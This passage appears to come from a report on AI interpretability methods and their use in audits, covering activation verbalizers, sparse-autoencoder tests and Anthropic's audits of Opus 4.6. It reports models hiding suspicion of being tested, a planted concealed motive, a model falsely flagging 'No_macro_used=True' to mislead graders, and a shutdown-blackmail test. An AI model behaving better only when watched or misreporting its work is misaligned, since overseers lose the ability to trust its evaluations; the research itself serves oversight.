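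The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, although training should favour true claims if they help more. General themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading for themes and corroborating the findings with other methods.

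Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable result in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. When they repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims in their descriptions. In one example, the source gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

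An automated judge produced those percentages by comparing each claim with the source text, so it could count a correct statement about what the model was about to write as unsupported. With the same descriptions, another model picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. A description can therefore be very informative as a whole even when most of its individual statements are unreliable, which is a problem if a court might quote a single sentence as evidence.

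The warm start may also affect the explanations. Lek and colleagues cite a July 2026 study by Zhang and Turner in which autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but gave explanations that differed in plausibility. The problem of several valid readings therefore also arises when the explanations are written in prose.

### Rewarding more of what a description conveys

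Lek and colleagues point out that the training can fail to reward a true and informative description. Suppose activations are equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). If an activation points right or left, the description "horizontal" correctly rules out up and down. But right and left average to zero, so the reconstructor has no better single guess than it had without the description. If it guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the description, the average error for that guess is also 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for providing it.

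In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a copy of the activation blurred by random noise, and has to remove the noise. If the blurred copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out up. The table gives the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Target model | Anthropic's release | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
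|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The descriptions stayed about as useful for most tasks, so this is a clear improvement. But even in the best result, three in five claims were unsupported. Lek and colleagues also warn that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole gain to the new reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post from the interpretability website Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) ask for benchmarks of these systems that aren't easy to game.

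Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use a different approach, AVPO. One model reconstructs the source text from a single activation, and a separate model answers questions using only that reconstruction, so anyone can inspect the text each answer is based on. Further training rewards reconstructions that preserve the gist, the details, and the names and numbers.

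In a test on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, AVPO invented a patient's name in 10 per cent of cases, compared with 87 to 99 per cent for three verbalizers trained to answer questions directly. However, it gave the correct name in only 3 per cent. It got the patient's sex right 70 per cent of the time, the same score as a model that saw no information about the patient, while the other verbalizers were almost always right.

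Before the further training, the system already invented names in just 6 per cent of cases and got the patient's sex right in 96 per cent, so that training probably didn't reduce the inventions. The two-stage design is a likelier cause, since a reconstruction that leaves out the name gives the second model nothing to repeat. Text inversion is also the explicit aim of AVPO. It could help establish what information an activation contains, but it doesn't reveal what the target model did with that information.

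### Whether this counts as direct interpretation

Natural language autoencoders can translate internal states into words, and they meet part of the definition. They start from the network's own activations, and editing a description can test whether the state it describes affects the output. But the reconstruction score checks a description only as a whole, and the editing experiments checked only a few selected claims. No verbalizer tested so far produces individual sentences that someone could rely on without checking them by another method.

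A true sentence might also have nothing to do with the decision, just as the toy lender's overdraft feature had no effect on the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their method can't reveal the algorithms a model uses or how representations combine across layers. They also say that some information might be impossible to put into words. For example, a model might be unable to describe a hidden trigger for its bad behaviour, even if a mechanistic method could detect it.

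Lenders also face a practical obstacle, because a natural language autoencoder begins as two copies of the target model, and an encoder of bank payments can't produce text. Zhao and colleagues show that the verbalizer needn't be a copy, since a small Qwen model learned to describe activations from larger Llama and Mistral models. But those were all language models, trained on text that could serve as the right answer. Somebody would have to test whether the approach works for payments.

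### Why not ask the model?

Unlike a payment encoder, a chat model can answer questions, and many chat models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Bauer and colleagues point out that reading this reasoning gives the same insight as an oracle in many settings, though not all. It also takes far fewer resources than using an oracle.

Written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number when the reward formula was absent. Adding the formula changed its answers, but it never mentioned the reward. Comparing the two prompts is enough to establish that omission without a verbalizer. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and an attribution graph indicated that it had relied mainly on an answer it had computed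 before using the tool. Written reasoning can also include steps that never happened, like the intermediate result that Claude 3.5 Haiku made up.

Other omissions are harder to prove. In seven sets of evaluations, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model suspected it was being tested, though it never said so in its written output. Nobody can observe such a suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts from eleven evaluations to look more realistic. Signs of suspicion became less frequent or stayed the same in every one, though some differences were within the noise. This supports the interpretation that the model suspected a test, but doesn't show how often it did.

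When asked about its answer afterwards, a model can combine clues that it hadn't put together when it wrote the answer, so its reply may be a new inference about the text. It may also answer dishonestly. Even a simple question about confidence can fail. Torrielli and colleagues cite work in which a linear classifier could predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct, while the model's stated confidence gave almost no indication.

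Written reasoning can also reveal more in one model than in the next. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. A company that relied on such reasoning to explain its decisions would have to retest the reasoning whenever it changed models.

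## Tests of interpretation methods where the right answer is known

Nobody can be certain whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test, because there is no independent record of what its internal states meant. Most claims about ordinary networks are hard to confirm for the same reason. If a feature named "illness" is active for a refused applicant, an auditor can check whether the name fits other customers and edit the feature, but she has no known right answer to compare the name with. Researchers therefore also test their methods on problems where they know the answer. They generate activations from features they made up, build networks that follow a chosen algorithm, or train a model to conceal something they already know. They also run the methods on random material to see what scores they get when there is nothing learned to find.

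### Made-up features

To make synthetic data, a researcher chooses feature directions v1, …, vn and builds each activation by adding up a few of them:

x = h1·v1 + … + hn·vn

Most of the strengths h are zero for any one x. The researcher gives a sparse autoencoder only the activations, then counts how many of the chosen directions appear in its dictionary.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 128 features in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity to some direction in the dictionary was at least 0.9. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the TopK design, which keeps only the K most active features for each input, recovered 98.4 per cent of the 128 features with K set to 20 and 23.4 per cent with K set to 50.

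A small example shows how too large a K can do this. Suppose every customer has exactly one of the three spending habits from the earlier example, which point along (1, 0) for pharmacy payments, (−0.5, 0.87) for gambling and (−0.5, −0.87) for foreign travel. If a dictionary of three features may use only one per customer, it has to learn those directions to reconstruct everyone perfectly. If it may use two, it can learn the three opposite directions instead and write pharmacy payments as

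(0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0)

With the other two habits, reconstruction is also perfect, but no learned feature has a similarity above 0.5 to a real one. Something like this may have happened at K = 50. A lender's engineers wouldn't know how many features their encoder really uses for each customer, so they couldn't tell whether their K was too large.

Chen and colleagues' method adjusts each feature's constant term so that the feature is active at a chosen frequency. It recovered every feature when the chosen frequencies covered the true ones, but only 3.9 per cent of features when the chosen frequencies were wrong. An earlier version of the paper, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), proves that a simpler form of the method finds all the features if the data follow the paper's statistical model and meet certain conditions. By contrast, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits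 of Sparse Autoencoders*, show theoretically that standard sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem, with 3,200 features represented by random directions in a space of only 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They gave four popular designs the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features, which nobody could do for a real model. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them and the other three designs recovered almost none. One of those three, BatchTopK, which applies its limit on active features across a batch of inputs, came close to only 3 of the 3,200, yet its reconstructions explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

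Real features aren't equally common, so the researchers also varied the frequencies, from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other designs 7 to 9 per cent, though all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Nearly all the features they found were common, which makes sense because the most common 8 per cent accounted for more than half of all feature activity, and missing a rare feature hardly affects the average error. A dictionary could therefore explain most of the variance in a lender's encoder and still have no feature for an applicant's rare illness.

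### Networks with a known algorithm

Synthetic activations can test whether a method finds features, but no network produced them, so there is no circuit to find. To test a method for finding circuits, researchers need a network whose computational steps they already know.

A researcher can build a very small test network by hand, such as the earlier example in which units u and v both register illness and each backs up the other. A method that deletes one unit at a time finds neither and scores 0 out of 2, while one that copies each unit's value from one customer's run to another's finds both. Tracr, a compiler for transformers, automatically turns a short program into weights. InterpBench, a benchmark for circuit discovery, instead uses transformers trained to follow a chosen circuit, so their weights look more like those of an ordinary network. With either tool, the researcher compares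 the circuit found by the method under test with the real one.

Testing an interpretation method against a known answer requires knowing how a network computes its output, as well as what it was trained to do. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention networks trained on formal languages and on the board game Othello as testbeds. The rules of Othello are exact, so a researcher can check whether some internal state tracks which squares are occupied. But the network's way of choosing moves came from training, so the researcher does not know it in advance. The XOR networks had the same limitation. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one of them that computed XOR perfectly, and a benchmark that scores circuits only by how well they reproduce a model's behaviour would give all 85 a perfect score.

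### A model with a planted motive

Language models are too large to build by hand, but researchers can train one to have a particular trait and test whether others can find it. Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective to test auditing methods. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes the first trial, in which four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective and three found it. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

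Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned this into a benchmark for automated auditors. The target is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which are the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. In the documents, the study finds that reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wins if its report establishes that the target knows its odd preferences are documented flaws of reward models, and a report that only lists the preferences doesn't count.

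Anthropic reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data succeeded between 12 and 15 per cent of the time. Without a natural language autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text didn't reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but no feature for the motive for including it.

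That is an improvement, but the audit still fails at least 85 per cent of the time. If each run independently had a 13 per cent chance of success, repeating the audit ten times would produce at least one success about three times in four, but the auditor of an ordinary model would have no answer sheet to show which of the ten reports, if any, was right.

The test also gave the autoencoder some advantages:

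- The researchers started it from a copy of the target, so its own weights already held some knowledge of the fictional study. It sometimes named the study even on generic prompts. They think its training drew out this knowledge, which would be useful in an audit, but it leaves open how much of a description came from the activation and how much from the describer's memory. Starting an autoencoder from a Haiku without the motive would help to separate the two.
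- They read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the motive. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read.

Searching the training data can also be a better use of an auditor's time than using the autoencoder. Agents that could search only the first-stage documents often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no benefit. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched data from the later stages, but they won more often with the autoencoder than without it.

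### A model that marks its own suspicions

Unlike a planted motive, which is the same in every conversation, a model's suspicion that it is being tested varies between prompts, so a benchmark for it needs a separate answer for each prompt. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises a test, and to mention neither the sign nor the test in its written reasoning. They then checked whether various tools could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared.

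The researchers tried ten linear probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words, and activation oracles. None of these tools consistently beat chance. The researchers had built them all on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the sign meant. They describe the setting as easy in several ways, because the model relies on obvious cues.

A test's scoring method can also make a tool look worse than it is. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle asked about sycophancy nearly always answered "no", so its accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. But when a true case was compared with a false one, the oracle gave "yes" a higher score in the true case 83 per cent of the time. Donnelly and colleagues scored their tools by this kind of ranking, so a habit of answering "no" can't explain why their tools failed.

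Errors in the answer sheet may partly explain the result. Given a system prompt stating that it belonged to a family that uses the sign, the trained model marked 99.7 per cent of questions from a general-knowledge exam, 14.8 per cent of conversations with real users, and 0.2 per cent of a set of scenarios that test whether a model will misbehave. The original Qwen had openly discussed the purpose of the test in 13.5 per cent of those scenarios. So the sign seems to follow exam-like questions better than tests in general. The trained model may have recognised some tests without marking them, in which case a tool that correctly detected this would be scored as wrong. The result is still a reason for caution about the earlier finding that natural language autoencoders detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested, although Donnelly and colleagues didn't test those autoencoders.

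### Random features and random networks

A different kind of check measures the score a method gets when it can learn much less. Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 and compared them with versions in which one part was kept at or near its random starting values. In one version, the feature directions never changed. In another, the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active, never changed. In the mildest version, the feature directions could change during training but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to where they started.

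With the mildest version, predictions of whether a feature would be active, based on the feature's description, were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for full training and 50 per cent for guessing. The mildest version also did about as well as full training, or better, on a test of editing features to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores are not enough to show that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

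Their conclusion seems right, but the mildest version is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still learn a lot, because it can acquire a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. The stricter versions did clearly worse on some measures. With JumpReLU, another of the designs, full training explained 85 per cent of the variance, fixed directions 58 per cent and a fixed encoder 60 per cent. On the editing test, BatchTopK scored 0.72 to 0.74 with full training and 0.57 to 0.62 with fixed directions. Fixed directions matched full training only on picking the single best feature for a concept, where both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one will often fit a concept by luck.

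Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in several settings the overall scores were similar to those for trained transformers.

This is less strange than it sounds, because a random network still passes on what goes into it. Suppose someone gives the toy lender's encoder random weights:

h = x1·(0.3, 0.9) + x2·(−1.2, 0.4)

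Overdrafts now lie along (0.3, 0.9). A dictionary that finds this direction has found a real overdraft feature, and the name "overdrafts" will predict its activity perfectly. But the encoder has learned nothing, and the feature exists only because overdrafts were in the data.

So a good score for feature names doesn't show that training produced the concept, let alone that the network uses it. If a lender's auditor reports a well-named feature for pharmacy payments, the name may be correct, but the finding may show little more than that the payments were in the customer's record. Heap and colleagues' result doesn't affect findings that depend on what a trained network does next, such as Haiku answering "Sacramento" after researchers swapped its Texas features for California ones. But causal tests can mislead too, as Sutter and colleagues' perfect scores on untrained networks showed.

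### How far the results carry over

Korznikov and colleagues left correlations between features out of their test, and argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. That is plausible but not certain, because real data can contain structure that helps. In the toy example, the axes could be identified from two months with different variances but not from one. So their recovery rates of 7 to 9 per cent are not an estimate for a lender's encoder. The experiment does refute the general claim that good reconstruction means the right features, since one counterexample is enough.

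A method's successes on these tests carry over to other networks less well than its failures. A compiled network usually keeps each step of its program in a separate place, and a method that works there may fail on a network where training has spread a step across many units. The planted motive was also unusually easy to put into words, because the model had been trained on documents that described it in plain English. There are no such documents about a bias that an encoder picks up from payment histories. Anthropic calls the auditing game a toy model and interprets the results cautiously.

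An auditor can run random controls on the system under investigation, so they don't depend on this kind of resemblance. She could train one dictionary on the lender's encoder and another, in the same way, on a copy with random weights, then compare the dictionaries' scores. A clear gap would suggest that the first dictionary had picked up something the encoder learned, but it wouldn't show that any particular feature was correctly named or affected the applicant's score.

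## Interpretation in audits of released models

Anthropic has also used these methods on models it was about to release, where nobody had a list of right answers. The fullest public account concerns Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and how it tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports readings from a sparse autoencoder, from attribution graphs and from the verbalizer that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published three months later. (The card calls the verbalizer an activation oracle, although it wrote free descriptions instead of answering questions.)

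The researchers mostly used these tools to explain strange behaviour and to judge whether the model had behaved well in safety tests only because it recognised them as tests.

### Explaining strange behaviour

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. The model replied in Russian to one message in which the writer's mother was asleep in the next room and the writer was drinking vodka. The vodka seems not to have caused the switch. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian at the word "next", before the vodka came up, and a feature for Russia became active at the same word. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other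 foreign languages.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They later found matching training data. This is the most convincing case in the audit because the interpretation led to a correct prediction about something outside the network. The interpretation also gave the engineers something they could fix.

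An auditor who relies on a single reading can get a model's motive wrong, though. When the rigged tool returned 492 and Opus 4.6 reported 491, the researchers first noticed features related to deception and wondered whether the model meant to mislead the user. But the attribution graph suggested that the model reported 491 because it had already worked out that answer. The verbalizer's output mentioned deception only after the model had written the wrong number. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced lines such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They concluded that the model hadn't planned to deceive anyone but had registered the discrepancy afterwards.

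In another case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated a triangle's area as 24 and then answered 48. An attribution graph traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the question, and the verbalizer produced the text "the standard answer is 48". The training records supported this explanation. They showed that a wrong label had led the training procedure to reward 48.

### Signs that the model suspected a test

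A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. To look for unstated suspicion of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. An automated grader decided whether each description showed awareness of a test, and one positive description was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent.

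Anthropic reports that this method flagged 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. It flagged less than 1 per cent of conversations from claude.ai users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The rate exceeded 5 per cent in ten of 16 tests (seven of alignment and nine of capability), including the seven in which the model never mentioned a test in writing.

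The 26 per cent figure does not mean that the model suspected a test a quarter of the time. Suppose each description independently had a 0.6 per cent chance of a positive grade. The chance of at least one positive among 50 would be

1 − 0.994⁵⁰ = 0.26

So one positive description in about 170 could produce the published figure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare sets of inputs.

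A constant rate of false alarms can't explain why tests scored so much higher than ordinary use, but the topic of the text might explain part of the difference. The method flagged two of 50 internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so a description could have mentioned tests without the model representing the conversation as a possible test. On SWE-bench, the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark, but the verbalizer began as a copy of Opus 4.6 and may itself have recognised a familiar type of problem.

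The method also missed cases where the model suspected it was being tested. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested more often than the verbalizer detected this suspicion. The descriptions did not mention the suspicion even next to the words that expressed it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model believed the situation was real.

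Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged. The researchers also edited the activations. They took the difference between the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and those for a matched prompt without that statement. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised the measured rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This confirms that the verbalizer responds to that direction, but it doesn't establish that the model had produced a signal for "test" without the edit.

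More independent support comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days. The system card includes its results:

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being in an evaluation | 2.3% | 11.0% |
| Picked out the evaluation from two conversations | 80% | 72% |
| Recognised a single conversation as an evaluation | 45.5% | 12.5% |

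The newer model was better at recognising tests when asked, but it mentioned them less often. These results come from the model's written output, so they don't depend on the verbalizer. However, they don't show whether the model was considering the question before anyone asked.

The combined evidence makes it likely that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without saying so. However, other tools failed in the experiment with the section sign, which is a reason not to trust any one detector alone.

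### Whether the readings changed a decision

Anthropic also investigated whether suspicion affected behaviour by suppressing four directions related to test awareness. Suppressing one of them, which contrasts a test with an ordinary conversation, moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, mostly cooperation with misuse or harmful instructions. The rate was higher than that of an unedited Opus 4.5 but lower than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three directions and a set of unrelated ones had much smaller effects. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero throughout.

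Anthropic gives two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may cooperate with misuse more readily in real use than in tests. Alternatively, reasoning about whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case this reasoning would also occur with real users and the edit removed a useful safeguard. The experiment's results are consistent with both explanations.

Anthropic used such evidence in its sabotage risk report, which assesses whether Opus 4.6 might pursue harmful goals of its own. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation. Anthropic thinks they would probably have caught harmful goals active in many contexts, but not ones active only in situations they didn't study. It says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment from them alone, so its argument also relies on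 behaviour, training and the limits of the model's abilities.

According to the system card, none of the misbehaviour found in testing was serious enough to affect the release assessment. The internal readings therefore made Anthropic more confident in a release, and there is no sign that they reversed or delayed one.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an unredacted version of the risk report that it received in March, after the release. It disagreed mainly about how well the alignment assessment could detect problems, since the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the results. Anthropic had argued that its realistic tests, suppression experiments and data from real use kept this risk under control. Readings of the model's internals had helped to identify the problem, but they didn't establish how much it mattered.

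In January 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of misalignment, examined two early versions of Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misalignment, but it declined to give a formal assessment because the model wrote about being in an evaluation so often that Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo could see this test awareness in the model's written output, without interpreting its internals.

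### Other audits and monitoring in use

Anthropic had also used internal readings in earlier audits. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers examined which features became more active during training and found that those for test awareness increased sharply. They made the same comparison for Opus 4.6 and found nothing they considered particularly concerning.

In one training exercise, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The verbalizer described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. The script itself showed that the model had broken the rule and denied it, so the internal reading was needed only for the motive, which is much harder to verify. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives figures for individual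 turns in the automated audits. Internal readings alone suggested test awareness in 6.5 per cent of turns, while the model expressed it in writing in 1.1 per cent. Another 9.4 per cent were unclear. These figures can't be compared with the 26 per cent for Opus 4.6, which counts whole problems.

Other organisations have begun to use these published readings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* matches the system card's findings to the institute's own list of warning signs. This makes the findings easier to use in policy but doesn't independently check what the activations meant. In June 2026, Anthropic again used internal analyses for Claude Mythos 5, and said they indicated that the model was aware, as it acted, that some of its reckless actions were transgressive.

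All of these audits are Anthropic's, so they say nothing about how common the practice is among other developers.

The audits also took place before release, which is different from running an internal detector in a product. The closest example to that is Anthropic's monitoring of selected features on a fraction of its training transcripts. Features for test awareness were active for a genuine reason in about one in a thousand reinforcement-learning transcripts. They pointed to faulty exercises, such as one with an empty database and one with a false theorem. But the model's suspicion usually appeared in the text, so a text search would have found most of these cases.

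Anthropic had another Claude model check at least 10 per cent of most employees' prompts to Opus 4.6 in Claude Code for bad behaviour. That monitor reads text, not activations. The risk report describes no monitoring for sabotage in outside customers' use beyond voluntary reports. Verbalizers probably need too much compute to run on every token, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think sparse autoencoders and linear probes might need little enough to be run on every token during training.

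### What outsiders can check

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations. Outsiders therefore often cannot apply these methods to the powerful commercial models that motivate much of the research. Orgad and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic audit as a good example of interpretability leading to action, but say that such successes are a relatively small part of the literature.

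Lek and colleagues could test the verbalizers that Anthropic released for open models, but outsiders can't rerun the analysis of Opus 4.6 without its activations. METR could question Anthropic's reasoning from the documents it received, but that doesn't show whether repeating a reading would give the same result.

It is also hard for outsiders to judge how cases were selected, because the developer decides which behaviours to investigate and which investigations to publish. The Russian reply is good evidence that a verbalizer can lead researchers to a real cause, but it would be more informative to know how many other leads they followed and how many were wrong. Without those numbers, a regulator can't estimate how likely the next reading is to be right.

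A lender that assessed loan applications with Opus 4.6 would, like any other outsider, see the model's written answers but not the activations behind them. If it refused an applicant, it would have to ask Anthropic to investigate. Anthropic might be able to explain the model's answer, since its researchers explained single replies in the cases of the Russian message and the rigged tool. But they chose those cases themselves and used several methods to support their conclusions, which would be a lot of work for one refused loan.

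The published percentages wouldn't help her either. A 16 per cent rate of test awareness in coding exercises describes a tendency of the model and doesn't show whether her income or her health lowered her score. None of these audits explained a decision about a real person, and no regulator or court in them accepted a reading of the model's internals as an explanation.

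## Studies of whether explanations serve regulators, courts and affected people

An accurate explanation of a model could still be useless to someone refused a loan if the lender chose the most flattering of several accurate explanations, or if the applicant couldn't tell it from a false one. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly with methods that explain a model from its inputs and outputs. The results also matter for methods that interpret an encoder's internal states, because a lender using them would have the same incentives.

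### Scoring methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten explainable AI (XAI) methods against several articles of the EU AI Act. Model-agnostic methods work on any type of model. They chose methods that at least ten of 30 recent surveys had covered. None of the ten methods examines a model's internal states.

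A legal expert on the team translated each article into properties that an explanation should have. Under Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, it should name only inputs that influenced the result and omit none that did. It should also be short, stay much the same for nearly identical cases and, to a lesser degree, resist manipulation. The team gave each method 1 to 5 points for each property, divided the points by 5, and grouped the properties under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A method's score for a group is

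w = Σ λ_s · score_s / Σ λ_s

where λ_s is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial requirement. The overall score is the average of the groups. Methods that describe only a model's general behaviour don't qualify for Article 86.

SHAP ranked first for every article. It compares a model's output with the output for a reference case and divides the difference among the inputs. Each input's share is an average over every order in which the inputs could change. For Article 86, SHAP scored 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, an average of 0.80. Anchors, which finds short if-then rules, came second with 0.68.

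The ranking depends heavily on the team's own judgements. ChatGPT proposed the first set of points, and the researchers changed every one of them after reviewing the literature. To test the ranking, they varied the legal weights λ by up to 0.2, which didn't change the order, but they didn't vary the points. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, received 1 point for stability because its results differ between runs. The same formula gives it an overall score of 0.67, and 4 points for stability would have raised that to 0.80, level with SHAP.

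Averaging also lets a method make up for failing a mandatory requirement by scoring well on others. Anchors got the lowest possible mark for stability and still came second, largely because its rules are short. A court probably wouldn't let short rules make up for instability. For now, the framework is most useful as a checklist. Sovrano and colleagues say their scores aren't proof of compliance, and they plan to have legal and technical experts test the framework on real systems.

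### Choosing among accurate explanations

SHAP's high stability rating assumes a fixed model and input. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider what happens when a company can choose the model and the explanation method. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own system, from adversarial ones, such as a disputed loan. A lender that expects an applicant to use an explanation against it has reason to choose an explanation the applicant can't contest.

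It may not have to lie. Suppose a lender's model deducts one point only if a customer has both frequent overdrafts and a low income, and a refused applicant has both. SHAP's answer depends on the reference customer:

- If the reference customer has neither problem, SHAP assigns half a point to each.
- If he has a low income but no overdrafts, SHAP assigns the whole point to her overdrafts.
- If he has overdrafts but an ordinary income, SHAP assigns the whole point to her income.

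The calculation is correct each time, so the lender can decide which factor to blame.

Bordt and colleagues found similar freedom in real data. They applied four attribution methods to one model's prediction about one person's income, and the methods did not all rank the same input as most important. They also found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs.

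Requiring a particular method wouldn't solve the problem, because explanations also depend on details of the model that barely affect its accuracy. In one experiment, a linear model and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. In another, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for a second model that reached the same decision.

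Bordt and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision. In the overdraft example, there is no unique way to divide the point between the two factors, but the lender could give a correct and complete account by saying that the model penalises the combination. For a large model, though, people may be unable to state the rule so briefly.

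These experiments used models trained with labels on tables of named inputs. With an encoder trained without labels, a company probably has more choice over which explanation to present, because it can also pick the pretraining task, the layer to read and the dictionary of features. Dictionaries differ between training runs, so a lender could train several and present one that had no feature for illness.

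### Manipulating explanations on purpose

Some explanation methods test a model on artificial records unlike any real customer's. A company can change how its model treats such records without affecting its decisions about real people. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that this kind of change could make explanations misleading. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack as making an unfair model give fair predictions when someone audits it, and compares this to carmakers cheating on emissions tests.

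An inspector might find such a trick in the code. X-hacking leaves less evidence. The analyst trains many models, each with ordinary and defensible settings, and reports one that is accurate enough and has the desired explanation. Sharma and colleagues named X-hacking after p-hacking, the practice of repeating statistical analyses until one looks significant.

To see how easy this is, they trained a standard random forest on each of 23 public datasets as a baseline, then ran software for an hour per dataset to train alternative models. Among the alternatives that were more accurate than the baseline, they checked how often the baseline's most important input had dropped out of the top three. It stayed in the top three in all of these models on about a third of the datasets, and dropped out in nearly all of them on about another third.

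A search that aimed for both accuracy and the desired explanation was faster. It found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and for 14 of those it took less than six minutes. On a dataset of credit approvals it took 2 minutes and 17 seconds. But in a separate test of hiding 92 important inputs, twelve-hour searches found no acceptable model for 20 of them.

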